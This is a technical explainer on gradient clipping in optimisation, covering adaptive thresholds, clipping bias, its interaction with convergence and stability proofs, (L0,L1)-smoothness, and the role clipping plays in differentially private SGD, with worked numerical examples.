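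ZClip keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation s of recent gradient norms. If a norm is z standard deviations above the mean, with z > 2.5, ZClip rescales the gradient to norm μ + (2.5²/z)s. With μ = 0.2 and s = 0.05, a norm of 0.35 (z = 3) shrinks to about 0.30, and a norm of 0.9 (z = 14) shrinks to about 0.22. The larger gradient ends up smaller, on the assumption that an extreme norm is mostly noise.

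One test in the ZClip paper used a one-billion-parameter model and a high learning rate. Training diverged early both without clipping and with a fixed threshold of 1, but remained stable with ZClip. The paper reports that ZClip removed the loss spikes in all but the most extreme settings tested.

AdaGC instead gives each tensor (one of the model's weight matrices or vectors) its own threshold. After 100 steps of global clipping, it limits the norm of each tensor's gradient to 1.04 times a running average of that tensor's past clipped gradient norms. This preserves the direction of each tensor's gradient but can change the direction of the full gradient, because the tensors' gradients can shrink by different factors.

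Wang and colleagues counted a spike whenever the training loss was at least ten standard deviations from its average over the preceding 1,000 steps. Training a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model for 9,000 steps produced three spikes with global norm clipping, nine with value clipping and none with AdaGC. On a Mixtral model trained for 36,000 steps, AdaGC reduced the count from 52 to zero.

The evidence that AdaGC produces better models is weaker. The Llama-2 model's average accuracy without worked examples in the prompt was 51.01 per cent with AdaGC and 49.69 per cent with global clipping. But Wang and colleagues chose AdaGC's settings by this model's accuracy on benchmark tasks, and one of the 12 settings they tried scored 48.88 per cent, lower than global clipping.

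The AdaGC paper also reports a gain of 2.48 points over global clipping on a ten-billion-parameter ERNIE model after 350 billion training tokens, with both methods using 10⁻¹⁵ for the tiny constant in Adam's denominator. With the more common 10⁻⁸, global clipping came within 0.1 points of AdaGC. After a trillion tokens, AdaGC's lead over global clipping was 0.35 points with the smaller constant and 0.21 points with the larger one.

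Adaptive thresholds change during training, so they do not supply the constant C that a theorem fixes beforehand. AdaGC's running average gives each new norm a weight of 0.01, so a tensor's threshold can rise by at most 0.04 per cent per step. At that rate, it could grow about 37-fold over 9,000 steps.

Spectral clipping applies the idea of value clipping to a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along a special set of perpendicular directions. If a gradient matrix has singular values 1 and 10, norm clipping at 1 shrinks them to about 0.10 and 0.995, while spectral clipping at 1 makes both 1. Spectral clipping therefore keeps a few very large singular values from dominating the rest.

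*Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, which clips the optimiser's updates in this way and can also clip the gradients beforehand. It approximates the clipping without computing the singular values. SPECTRA lowered the validation loss with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and with three other optimisers. The trained models also had smaller weights.

### Shorter steps on the same loss

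With plain SGD, norm clipping limits each step to length ηC, so T steps move the parameters at most ηCT from where they started. This holds for any loss, including deep-network losses that have no gradient bound or smoothness constant.

Clipping does not change the loss function. For the loss w²/2 at w = 1,000, with C = 1 and η = 0.01, a clipped step moves w by 0.01 but lowers the loss by about 10, because the slope there is 1,000. A loss with gradient bound 1 could change by at most 0.01 over that distance. Any part of a proof that uses G to limit how much the loss varies between two points therefore still requires a bound on the unclipped gradient.

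A convergence proof also requires the steps to follow the gradient of the loss being analysed. Clipped gradients are sometimes the true gradients of another loss, and the proof then applies to that loss instead.

### Clipped squared loss is a Huber loss

In generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, the loss depends on the parameters w only through their inner product with the features x. The loss on one example is f(u), where u = ⟨w, x⟩ and f is convex. By the chain rule, its gradient is f′(u)x. For any w, this is a multiple of x, with norm |f′(u)|·‖x‖₂.

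Norm clipping therefore only caps the magnitude of the slope f′(u) at C/‖x‖₂. Since f is convex, f′ never decreases as u grows, and this remains true after capping. The clipped gradient is therefore the gradient of another convex loss, which equals f where |f′(u)| ≤ C/‖x‖₂ and is linear where f is steeper. Song and colleagues prove this for any convex f, including those with kinks.

For the squared loss ½(u − y)², the slope is the residual r = u − y. Clipping replaces the loss with

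- ½r² if |r| ≤ B
- B|r| − ½B² if |r| > B

where B = C/‖x‖₂. (Without the factor ½ in the squared loss, the cut-off would be C/(2‖x‖₂).) This is the Huber loss from robust statistics, which treats small errors like squared loss and large ones like absolute error. Brown, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024), in *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression*, note that each example has its own cut-off. With C = 1, clipping starts at a residual of 1 if the feature vector has norm 1, but at 0.1 if it has norm 10. A Huber loss with the same cut-off B for every example would not bound the gradients in the same way, since they could be as large as B‖x‖₂.

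The new loss can have a very different minimiser. Suppose ten examples all have x = 1, nine with label 0 and one with label 100. Squared loss is smallest at the mean label, w = 10. With per-example clipping at C = 1, the outlier's gradient is −1 and each of the other nine gradients is w, so they sum to zero at w = 1/9. Clipping the full-batch gradient leaves the minimiser at 10, because the clipped average is zero only where the average is zero.

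### A threshold that is too low

Clipping can ruin a model even when the data contain no outliers that the user might want to ignore. Song and colleagues show this for logistic regression with one parameter. Two thirds of the examples have x = 1/2 and label 1, and one third have x = 1 and label −1. At w = 0, each example with label 1 has gradient −1/4 and each with label −1 has gradient 1/2. Since there are twice as many examples with label 1, the gradients sum to zero and w = 0 minimises the loss.

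With clipping at C = 0.1, all the gradients at w = 0 have magnitude 0.1, so the more numerous examples outweigh the others and w increases. It stops increasing when the gradients of the more numerous examples have shrunk to 0.05, at w = 2 ln(1/C − 1), or about 4.4. The logistic loss there is about 1.54, compared with 0.69 at w = 0, where the model ignores the features.

More data or longer training does not fix this, because the algorithm converges to the minimum of the wrong loss. For C below 1/4, Song and colleagues prove that the excess loss is at least proportional to ln(1/C), given enough data. In this dataset, the minimiser starts to move once C falls below 1/2. No gradient here can exceed 1, so clipping at a threshold of 1 has no effect.

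### Clipped gradients that belong to no loss

Outside generalised linear models, the clipped gradient may not be the gradient of any loss. For example, the convex loss u + v²/2, with parameters u and v, has gradient (1, v), which norm clipping at C = 1 turns into (1, v)/√(1 + v²). No function has this gradient, because the first component varies with v but the second doesn't vary with u, so the mixed partial derivatives differ.

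Suppose some function had this clipped gradient everywhere. Follow it around a rectangle, starting at (0, 0):

- Moving to (1, 0), the slope along the path is 1, so the function rises by 1.
- Moving up to (1, √3), it rises by some amount. (The amount is also 1.)
- Moving back to (0, √3), the slope in u is now only 1/2, because the gradient has norm 2 there. The function falls by 1/2.
- Moving down to (0, 0), it falls by exactly as much as it rose on the way up, because the clipped gradient does not depend on u.

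The clipped gradient here is not the gradient of any function, because clipping shrinks the original gradient by different factors in different places. If such a function existed, its value would rise by 1/2 along a path that returns to its starting point, which is impossible.

Song and colleagues prove that this happens in softmax regression, the extension of logistic regression to several classes. With two classes, all of an example's gradients lie along one line, as in the previous argument. With three or more, their direction depends on how the model divides its probability among the wrong classes. For any threshold low enough to clip some gradients, the clipped gradients are not the gradients of any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, in a mild technical sense. This rules out every ordinary convex loss. The result also holds when the gradient for each class is clipped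 separately.

The result means that a proof can no longer treat clipped training as ordinary gradient descent on some other convex loss. Song and colleagues say that clipped training may still minimise the original loss well in practice.

A penalty on the weights causes the same difficulty. With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂², the gradient for a generalised linear model becomes f′(u)x + λw, which is no longer a multiple of x. Clipping only f′(u)x and then adding λw avoids this, because the result is the gradient of the clipped loss plus the penalty.

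### What clipping does to the stability proof

The stability proof for smooth convex losses compares two models whose training sets differ in one example. When SGD draws that example, per-example clipping replaces the gradient bound G with the clipping threshold C, so the distance between the models grows by at most 2ηC in that step, however large the raw gradients are. Bounding the resulting difference in loss still requires G, the bound on the raw gradients.

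The proof also relies on a step on a shared example never moving the models farther apart, a property that clipping can destroy. Asi, Liu and Tian (2024) construct a two-dimensional counterexample in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*. In one instance, the models are at (−1, 0) and (0, 0), which are 1 apart. Their gradients on a shared example are (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.87), and the step size is 1. A convex quadratic loss with β = 2 has these gradients, so the step size is within the limit of 2/β.

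Without clipping, the models move to (−2, 0) and (−1.5, −0.87), which are still a distance of 1 apart. Clipping with C = 1 leaves the first gradient unchanged because its norm is 1, but shrinks the second, which has norm 1.73, to (0.87, 0.5). The second model therefore moves only to (−0.87, −0.5), and the distance between the models grows to about 1.24.

Asi and colleagues give such a pair of gradients for every positive distance between the models, so the problem remains even when the models are far apart. Their example covers a single step. They do not show that the growth continues over a whole run, but a proof has to allow for that possibility. Norm clipping never increases the distance between two gradients, so smoothness still limits the growth to a factor of 1 + ηβ per step. These factors can compound over a run, as they can with nonconvex losses.

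Asi and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting how often clipping happens. As long as the models are within 6ηC of each other, a clipped step on a shared example adds at most 12η²βC to their distance. Unclipped steps on shared examples add nothing. Their algorithm counts the clipped steps, with added noise to keep the count private, and stops without an answer if there are too many. If it finishes, the models stay within 6ηC of each other. The method therefore suits data with few large gradients, and it requires a small enough smoothness constant.

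Generalised linear models again avoid the problem. On a shared example, both models' gradients are multiples of x, so the step changes the difference between the models only along x. Without clipping, the step moves the models toward each other and cannot overshoot so far that they end up further apart. Capping the two slopes can bring the slopes closer together but cannot reverse their order, so the correction stays the same or shrinks, possibly to zero, and still cannot leave the models further apart. Asi and colleagues use this to give a simpler algorithm for these models that doesn't need to count clipped steps.

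For smooth generalised linear models, the expected distance after T steps is therefore at most (2C/n)·Σηₜ, which is the original bound with C in place of G. With C = 1, n = T = 50,000 and a step size of 0.01, the bound is 0.02. If the feature vectors have norm at most 1, a distance of 0.02 changes the clipped squared loss on any example by at most 0.02. But it can change the ordinary squared loss ½r² by about 2 on a test example with a residual of 100.

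## How clipping changes convergence, and the bias it adds

When gradients are exact, norm clipping shortens some steps of gradient descent without changing their direction, so training can still stop only where the gradient is zero. On losses with very uneven curvature, clipping can greatly reduce the number of steps needed. When gradients are computed from randomly drawn examples, clipping can also change the average direction of the steps. Training may then settle where the true gradient is not zero, no matter how small the step size is.

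### Curvature that grows with the gradient

A fixed step size has to be small enough for the sharpest curvature a run meets. On a parabola with curvature k, any step size above 2/k takes gradient descent farther from the minimum at every step. The smoothness constant β bounds the curvature over the whole space, so a step size based on β can be needlessly small where the curvature is lower.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training*, proposed a condition that lets the curvature vary. A twice-differentiable loss is (L₀, L₁)-smooth if

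‖∇²F(w)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇F(w)‖₂ for every w

where the left-hand side is the largest curvature at w in any direction. With L₁ = 0 this is ordinary smoothness with β = L₀. The function w⁴ is not smooth in the ordinary sense, because its curvature 12w² has no upper limit. But 12w² never exceeds the gradient norm 4|w|³ by more than 16, so w⁴ satisfies the new condition with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1.

Zhang and colleagues based the condition on measurements from training a three-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory, to predict the next word in 887,000 words of text. Every five steps during the first pass over the data, they compared the gradient norm with an estimate of the local curvature, which was the largest change in the gradient per unit of distance along the next step. On logarithmic scales, the curvature clearly rose with the gradient norm. They suspect this happens because the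 formulas for a deep network's gradient and curvature share many factors, such as products of the layers' weight matrices.

The pattern depended on how Zhang and colleagues trained the network. It was strong with the usual settings for this model, a learning rate of 30 and clipping at 0.25, and much weaker at a learning rate of 2. In ResNet20, an image classifier, it was absent under standard training but appeared with clipping and a high learning rate. They think clipping lets a run cross sharply curved regions, whereas an unclipped run needs a low learning rate to avoid diverging and stays where the curvature hardly varies.

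So the evidence covers only the paths of particular runs. Over the whole parameter space, even the two-weight network from the earlier discussion of deep networks violates the condition.

### Fixed steps against clipped steps

If the curvature at w is at most L₀ + L₁‖∇F(w)‖₂, a sensible step size there is 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇F(w)‖₂). Clipped descent with η = 1/L₀ and C = L₀/L₁ multiplies the gradient by the smaller of 1/L₀ and 1/(L₁‖∇F(w)‖₂), which is between one and two times that step size.

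Let Δ = F(w₁) − inf F be the excess loss at the start, and let γ be the gradient norm that training should reach. For η = 1/(10L₀) and a suitable threshold, Zhang and colleagues prove that clipped descent needs at most

20L₀Δ/γ² + 20 max(1, L₁²)Δ/L₀

steps. No bound on the gradient appears. For descent with a fixed step size they do need one. They assume that the gradient norm is at most M wherever the loss is no higher than at the start, and prove that 4(L₀ + ML₁)Δ/γ² steps are enough. They also show that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no choice of fixed step size avoids the dependence on M.

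The proof of this lower bound uses two losses that need very different step sizes. For example, with L₀ = L₁ = 1 and M = 1,000,000, the steep loss is e^(|w|−1) for |w| > 1 and a parabola for |w| ≤ 1. Its slope at w = 14.8 is about a million, so a run that starts there with a step size above about 0.00003 jumps past −14.8 and moves farther out with every later step. The shallow loss has a slope of only 0.2 except near its minimum. A run that starts with a loss 10 above the minimum has to travel a distance of about 49 before the slope falls, which takes about 8.3 million steps with a step size of 0.00003.

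Clipped gradient descent with η = 0.1 and C = 1 works on both losses. On the steep loss, it moves 0.1 per step and reaches the parabola after about 140 steps. On the shallow loss, it never clips, moves 0.02 per step and covers the distance in about 2,500 steps.

The comparison is only with a fixed step size that the user chooses without knowing which loss it will be used on. Zhang and colleagues also note that dividing each gradient by its norm plus a constant gives the same guarantee as clipping, up to a constant factor.

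In real training the gap is much smaller than in this construction. For a two-layer LSTM, the estimated constants implied that gradients would end up about five times smaller with clipping than without, and the measured factor was about three. ResNet20 reached 95.2 per cent test accuracy with clipping, level with the 95.0 per cent from well-tuned SGD with momentum.

### What the threshold costs when gradients are exact

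The theorem for clipped descent prescribes a particular C. Koloskova and colleagues allow any threshold. For step sizes up to 1/(9(L₀ + CL₁)), they bound the average gradient norm over T steps by a constant times

√(Δ/(ηT)) + Δ/(ηTC)

The threshold C appears only in the second term, which falls as 1/T while the first falls as 1/√T. With Δ = 10, η = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the first term is 0.1. The second is 0.01 for C = 1, 0.1 for C = 0.1 and 1 for C = 0.01. Clipping therefore slows convergence only a little as long as the threshold is no lower than the target gradient norm. In the paper's experiments with logistic regression, such thresholds likewise slowed training by no more than a constant factor.

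A lower threshold also permits a larger step size, because the step-size limit decreases as L₀ + CL₁ increases. Setting C = L₀/L₁ already achieves most of that gain, since the sum is then 2L₀. Lowering C further can at most double the permitted step size, while the second term of the convergence bound keeps growing.

For convex losses the picture is similar. The excess loss is at most a constant times

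R²/(ηT) + βR⁴/(η²T²C²)

and again only the term that falls faster contains C.

Clipping adds relatively more steps under strong convexity, because unclipped descent is so fast. Take w²/2 with η = 0.5 and a start at w = 1,000. Each unclipped step halves w, so 20 steps bring it to about 0.001. With C = 1, a step covers at most 0.5, so reaching w = 1 takes about 2,000 steps, and reaching 0.001 takes ten more. In general, a clipped run needs at least about R/(ηC) steps to cover the starting distance R, whereas the number of unclipped steps grows only with the logarithm of R. The number of extra steps does not depend on the final accuracy, so it is formally still a lower-order term. In this example, though, w would have to be halved about 2,000 times after reaching 1 before that part of the run took as many steps as the clipped part.

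The factor β in the convex bound is a problem for losses that are only (L₀, L₁)-smooth. Koloskova and colleagues can replace it with the largest value of L₀ + L₁‖∇F(wₜ)‖₂ during the run, but Gaash, Levy and Carmon (2025), in *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L₀, L₁)-Smooth Functions*, point out that gradients can be exponentially large in L₁R. For example, the function eʷ + e⁻ʷ has L₀ = 2 and L₁ = 1, but its slope is about 485 million at distance 20 from the minimum. Gaash, Levy and Carmon credit two other groups with proofs that avoid this problem. Clipped descent with exact gradients reaches an excess loss of order L₀R²/T once T exceeds a multiple of L₁²R², where L₁²R² is 400 in this example.

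### Why clipped gradients need not average to zero

At a minimum of the average loss, the per-example gradients sum to zero, but most of them are not zero. Often a few large gradients in one direction balance many small ones in the other. Clipping shrinks the large ones and leaves the small ones unchanged, so the sum is no longer zero and training drifts away from the minimum. For squared loss in linear regression, this is the shift from the mean towards the minimiser of a Huber loss. The clipping bias is the difference between the expected clipped gradient and the true gradient ∇F(w).

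Koloskova and colleagues study the bias with a loss that is ½(w + a)² with probability p and ½w² otherwise. The gradient is then w + a or w, with mean w + pa and standard deviation σ = a√(p(1 − p)). Choosing a = 4 and p ≈ 0.067 gives σ = 1.

The minimum is at w = −pa ≈ −0.268. There the common gradient is −0.268 and the rare one is 3.73, and weighted by their probabilities they cancel. With C = 1, clipping cuts the rare gradient to 1 and does not touch the common one. The average clipped gradient is now (1 − p)w + p, which is zero at

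w = −p/(1 − p) ≈ −0.072

Clipped training settles around this point, where the true gradient is −0.072 + 0.268 = 0.196. A smaller step size reduces the fluctuations but does not move the point. Koloskova and colleagues saw this on a 100-parameter quadratic with skewed noise and in logistic regression with one example per step. Smaller step sizes led to smaller gradients without clipping, but only down to a floor with clipping.

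### How large the bias can be

In the example, raising C to 2 lowers the remaining gradient to 0.124. Any threshold above 3.73 removes the bias, because clipping then doesn't change the rare gradient at the minimum. However, no threshold works for every problem with σ = 1, because the rare gradient can always be made larger and rarer without changing σ.

Koloskova and colleagues use this to prove two lower bounds. If C ≤ 2σ, there is a loss of this type for which the true gradient has norm at least σ/12 at every resting point of clipped training. If C > 2σ, there is a loss of this type for which that norm is at least σ²/(6C) at every resting point.

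Their theorem for the large-threshold case also gives the condition C ≤ 2σ, which appears to be a misprint for C ≥ 2σ. The proof sets a = 2C, so p(1 − p) = σ²/(4C²), and requires this to be at most 1/16, which holds exactly when C ≥ 2σ. For example, with σ = 1 and C = 10, a is 20 and p is about 0.0025. The minimum is at −0.050, but clipped training settles at −0.025, where the true gradient is 0.025, compared with a lower bound of 0.017.

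A matching upper bound holds for (L₀, L₁)-smooth losses, convex or not, whenever the noise has standard deviation at most σ. For the same step sizes as before, the smallest expected gradient norm in T steps is at most a constant times

min(σ, σ²/C) + σ√(η(L₀ + CL₁)) + √(Δ/(ηT)) + Δ/(ηTC)

The second term disappears as the step size shrinks, and the last two disappear as the run gets longer. The first stays.

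Clipping at threshold C adds a bias of at most σ²/(2C) when the true gradient has norm at most C/2. If the noise on one example has norm n, that example's gradient has norm at most C/2 + n, so if it is clipped, it loses at most n − C/2 of its length. Because (n − C)² ≥ 0, this loss is at most n²/(2C). Averaging over the examples gives the bound, since σ² bounds the mean of n².

If C is small compared with σ, the proof only guarantees that the gradient norm falls to order σ. While the true gradient is longer than 6σ, at least eight ninths of the stochastic gradients lie within 3σ of it and point in roughly the right direction, so the loss still falls on average. Once the true gradient is shorter than that, the proof no longer guarantees this decrease, and the lower bound shows that no such guarantee is possible.

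Larger batches reduce the bias only if the gradients are averaged before clipping. Batch clipping applies the threshold to an average of B gradients, whose noise has standard deviation σ/√B, so for large enough B the bias falls to the order of σ²/(BC). At the minimum in the example with C = 1, a batch of 100 contains about seven rare examples on average. Clipping would act only on a batch with at least 32, which practically never occurs. Per-example clipping shortens each rare gradient before averaging, so a larger batch reduces the random fluctuation but not the bias. Some earlier proofs removed the bias by letting the batch size grow in proportion to T.

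### Symmetric noise

The lower bounds depend on asymmetric noise. In *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, Chen, Wu and Hong (2020) study symmetric noise, where any noise vector ξ is as likely as −ξ. The gradients ∇F(w) + ξ and ∇F(w) − ξ are then equally likely. If ∇F(w) = (1, 0), ξ = (3, 4) and the clipping threshold C is 1, these gradients are (4, 4) and (−2, −4), and clipping shortens them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.45, −0.89). The first entries add up to 0.26, so the sum of the clipped gradients still has a positive component along the true gradient.

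Chen and colleagues prove that no such pair ever points against the true gradient on balance. With g standing for a stochastic gradient at w, their theorem is

⟨∇F(w), E clip(g)⟩ ≥ P(‖ξ‖₂ < C/4) · ‖∇F(w)‖₂ · min(‖∇F(w)‖₂, ¾C)

where P is the probability that the noise is small. If this probability stays away from zero, clipped SGD on a smooth loss brings the gradient to zero, even when it clips almost every gradient.

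If the noise is never smaller than C/4, the theorem gives no guarantee, and clipped SGD can fail to move towards the minimum even when the noise is symmetric. Suppose C = 1 and two equally likely examples have the squared losses ½(w − 3)² and ½(w + 3)². The noise is always 3 or −3, so it is symmetric, but its magnitude always exceeds C/4. For every w between −2 and 2, the two clipped gradients are −1 and 1. These cancel on average, so clipped SGD has no tendency to move towards the minimum at 0.

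The argument doesn't require the noise to be exactly symmetric. Asymmetry helps if the noise tends to point along the true gradient. Otherwise, it weakens the guarantee by at most a distance between the actual noise distribution and a symmetric one.

Chen and colleagues tested how symmetric real gradients are by training small convolutional networks with differential privacy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a clipping threshold of C = 1, and projecting the per-example gradients onto random planes. The projected gradients were asymmetric before training and became more symmetric as it went on. After nine passes over MNIST, all eight projections looked roughly symmetric. The angles between per-example gradients and the full gradient were also spread about evenly on both sides of 90 degrees.

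This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it rests on judging plots by eye for two small networks. A random projection also adds up thousands of entries, which tends to even out asymmetries in individual ones, though the method did detect the asymmetry at the start. Chen and colleagues suspect that other architectures behave differently, since earlier work on private LSTMs found that a threshold around 10 worked best.

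For lopsided gradients, they propose adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation k to each parameter's gradient before clipping. In one example, three squared losses have labels −3, −3 and 9, so the minimum is at 1. With C = 1, clipped training settles at −2.5, where two gradients of 0.5 cancel the third, which is clipped to −1. Adding noise with k = 10 before clipping moves the resting point to about 0.78. The noise smooths the corners of the clipping function, so the expected clipped gradient becomes nearly proportional to the original one, and gradients that cancelled before clipping nearly cancel afterwards. In general, the bias term in their theorem shrinks in proportion to 1/k². Heavy noise also weakens the signal. In this example, the average clipped gradient near the resting point is only about 7 per cent of the true gradient.

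### Bounded noise

If the noise never exceeds some σ_max, and C is larger than σ_max, clipping has no effect where the true gradient is zero, so the average step at the minimum is again zero. Zhang and colleagues rely on this assumption in their theorem for stochastic gradients.

Mukherjee and Liu (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping*, show that under this assumption the expected clipped gradient is a descent direction everywhere:

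⟨∇F(w), E clip(g)⟩ ≥ (1 − σ_max/C) · min(‖∇F(w)‖₂², C‖∇F(w)‖₂)

Clipping shortens any gradient by at most ‖∇F(w)‖₂ + σ_max − C, and subtracting this worst case gives the inequality. When C = 2σ_max, the factor in front is one half.

From this, Mukherjee and Liu derive a guarantee about single runs rather than averages over runs. For smooth losses and suitably shrinking step sizes, the smallest gradient norm in the first t steps goes to zero with probability one, at a rate that can come arbitrarily close to t^(−1/4). The result also covers Gaussian noise added after clipping, as in private training, and they extend it to SGD with momentum.

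The weakness of this assumption is that a single outlier can make σ_max very large. In a dataset of 50,000 examples whose gradient noise has standard deviation 1, σ_max can reach about 224, and a threshold above that would hardly ever clip the other examples' gradients. By the calculation above, a threshold of 10 limits the bias near a minimum to 0.05 without any assumption about the largest gradient, and a bias that small will often be acceptable.

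### Heavy tails and thresholds that grow

Heavy-tailed gradients may have infinite standard deviation, so a common assumption is instead that E‖ξ‖₂^q ≤ σ^q for some q between 1 and 2, where σ is a standard deviation only when q = 2. Clipping helps here because rare, huge gradients can ruin a run. Without clipping, the number of steps needed to succeed with probability 1 − δ can grow as a power of 1/δ, but with clipping it can depend on δ only through log(1/δ).

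Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, analyse smooth losses with any fixed threshold. In the convex case with C above 4βR, the two main parts of their bound on the excess loss, up to constants, are

R · C^(1−q/2) · √(σ^q ln(T/δ)/T) and R · σ^q/C^(q−1)

The first part comes from random fluctuations and the second from the clipping bias. For q = 2, the second part is R times the familiar σ²/C. Raising the threshold increases the first part and lowers the second.

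Both parts shrink to zero only if the threshold C grows with the run length T. They are equal when C is about σ(T/ln(T/δ))^(1/q), the threshold that Sadiev and colleagues used in 2023 to prove convergence to the exact minimum. The excess loss then falls as T^(−(q−1)/q), apart from logarithms. For example, if q = 1.5 and R = σ = 1, a run of a million steps needs a threshold of 10,000, and each part is 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

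With a threshold fixed at 100, the fluctuation part falls to 0.003 after a million steps, but the bias part stays at 0.1. Vatan Khah and colleagues describe the fixed threshold as giving a faster rate, 1/√T instead of T^(−1/3) in this example. Only the fluctuation part shrinks at that rate, and the total is about five times larger than with the threshold that gives T^(−1/3). The result matters mainly for private training, where the added noise grows with the threshold C and must be balanced against the bias.

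### Drawing a second gradient

The bias arises because the same gradient determines both the direction of a step and how much clipping shortens it. Gaash and colleagues separate the two by drawing two independent gradients at the current point in each step, computing the shrinking factor min(1, C/‖g‖₂) from one, and applying it to the other. Since the factor is independent of the gradient it multiplies, the average step is exactly the average factor times the true gradient. In the example with two parabolas, the average step at −0.268 is zero again.

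For convex (L₀, L₁)-smooth losses whose noise is about as light-tailed as a Gaussian, they prove that the excess loss is, with high probability and apart from logarithms, of order

L₀R²/T + σR/√T

once T is larger than a multiple of L₁²R². This is the rate for ordinary smooth losses with β = L₀. The constant L₁ affects only how long the run has to be before the guarantee applies. According to Gaash and colleagues, earlier analyses of this stochastic problem either assumed that one set of parameters minimises every example's loss or had bounds that could grow exponentially with L₁R.

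Unlike ordinary clipping, the method puts no fixed limit on the length of a step, because a small gradient may set the factor to 1 and a huge one may then supply the direction. It also uses twice as many gradients, and for noisy problems the threshold in the theorem grows as √T.

In their own tests, the second gradient brought no benefit. On a 20-parameter loss of the form ‖Aw‖₂⁴, clipped SGD clearly outperformed SGD without clipping, but drawing one gradient per step did as well as drawing two when the total number of gradients was the same. The noise was Gaussian and therefore symmetric, which is the case where clipping bias does the least harm, so the test is weak evidence about asymmetric gradient noise.

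### Models that fit all the data

If some w* minimises every example's loss at once, every per-example gradient is zero there and clipping has nothing to shrink.

When the losses are convex and a single point w* minimizes all of them, clipping also cannot stall the run away from a minimum. By convexity, the inner product of an example's gradient with w − w* is at least that example's excess loss, so it is never negative. Norm clipping multiplies the gradient by a positive number, which does not change the sign. The average clipped gradient can therefore be zero only where every example's loss is at its minimum. This argument fails for the two parabolas because their minima lie 4 apart.

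Gaash and colleagues report a rate that Gorbunov and colleagues proved for this case in 2024. For n convex, (L₀, L₁)-smooth losses with a common minimiser, clipped SGD reaches an expected excess loss of order L₀R²/T, the same as with exact gradients, once T exceeds a multiple of nL₁²R². This threshold can be large because it grows with n. With 50,000 examples and L₁R = 10, nL₁²R² is five million steps, or 100 passes over the data.

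## How clipping makes private training possible

Ordinary training usually clips the average gradient of each batch to keep a rare huge gradient from ruining a run. Private training must limit how much any single example can affect the model, so it clips each example's gradient separately and then adds enough random noise to hide the remaining influence. The clipping threshold determines how much noise is needed.

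### Differential privacy and sensitivity

Differential privacy compares the results of a randomised training algorithm M on two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one contains an extra example. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible outcomes,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Suppose δ = 0 and someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular record was in the training data. With ε = 1, seeing the trained model can raise that probability to at most 73 per cent. With ε = 2 the limit is 88 per cent, and with ε = 10 it is 99.995 per cent. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that analysts typically choose ε below 1 for simple statistics such as the mean of a column, but accept values up to 10 in deep learning. A nonzero δ allows the ε limit to fail with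 a small probability, preferably below 1/n for n examples.

The privacy guarantee in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) is meant to hold even against an observer who knows the training method, has the final parameters and controls every training example except the one being protected.

A deterministic algorithm cannot satisfy the definition unless its output is the same for every dataset, because any example that changes the output changes it with certainty. The usual remedy adds noise in proportion to the sensitivity Δ, the most that one extra example can change the computed quantity in L2 norm. The Gaussian mechanism adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation zΔ to every entry. By a standard bound that Abadi and colleagues quote, z = 5 gives ε of about 0.95 with δ = 10⁻⁵.

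If gradients are unbounded, no amount of noise is enough to guarantee privacy. Take the squared loss with x = 1, whose gradient is 2(w − y), where the label y can be any number. Whatever the noise's standard deviation s, some label produces a gradient of size 10s. The noisy sums with and without that example are then centred 10 standard deviations apart. Using a cut-off halfway between the centres to guess whether the example was included gives the wrong answer about 3 times in 10 million, so for small δ, ε must be at least 15. A gradient of 20s raises that minimum to 53, and larger gradients raise it without limit.

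Such an example matters even if the actual dataset doesn't contain it, because the definition covers every example that someone could add. Measuring the largest gradient in the data therefore doesn't help, and would itself reveal something about the data. Lee and Kifer (2020), in *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping*, add that rescaling the inputs, such as changing the pixel range from 0–255 to 0–1, does not solve the problem for deep networks. Millions of weights can still produce a very large gradient in the worst case.

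### From an assumed bound to an enforced one

Early private learning methods assumed bounded gradients. One of them, output perturbation, minimises the training objective and then adds noise to the final parameters. If every example's loss is convex and G-Lipschitz, and a squared penalty makes the objective μ-strongly convex, replacing one of n examples moves the exact minimiser by at most 2G/(μn). With G = 1, μ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, this limit is 0.004, so a little noise is enough. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) places this method before a 2014 version of SGD that adds noise at every step. That version also assumed a Lipschitz loss.

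The bounded-gradient assumption is easy to satisfy in logistic regression by shrinking any feature vector longer than 1 to length 1. Deep networks have no usable bound G on their gradients. No one has a tight description of how their final parameters depend on each example either, so Abadi and colleagues argue that adding worst-case noise to those parameters would destroy the model. Lee and Kifer note that an earlier private method for deep networks required ε in the hundreds or thousands.

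Abadi and colleagues instead enforced the bound during training. A step of their algorithm, DP-SGD, with an expected batch size of B works as follows:

1. Include each of the n examples in the batch independently, with probability q = B/n.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example in the batch.
3. Multiply each gradient by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖₂).
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation zC to every entry of the sum.
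6. Divide by B.
7. Move the parameters against the result, by the step size η.

Adding an example adds one clipped gradient to the sum, so the sum changes by at most C, whatever the loss function and the current parameters. In the earlier batch with one gradient of 100 and nine of −1, clipping at C = 1 gives a sum of −8. Removing the large gradient changes the sum to −9. Without clipping, the sum would go from 91 to −9. With z = 1, the noise added to the sum has a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by the batch size of 10 gives an average of −0.8 before noise, and the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.1.

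The noisy average is private, so anything computed from it is also private. Adam or another optimiser can therefore replace plain SGD in the last step without weakening the guarantee.

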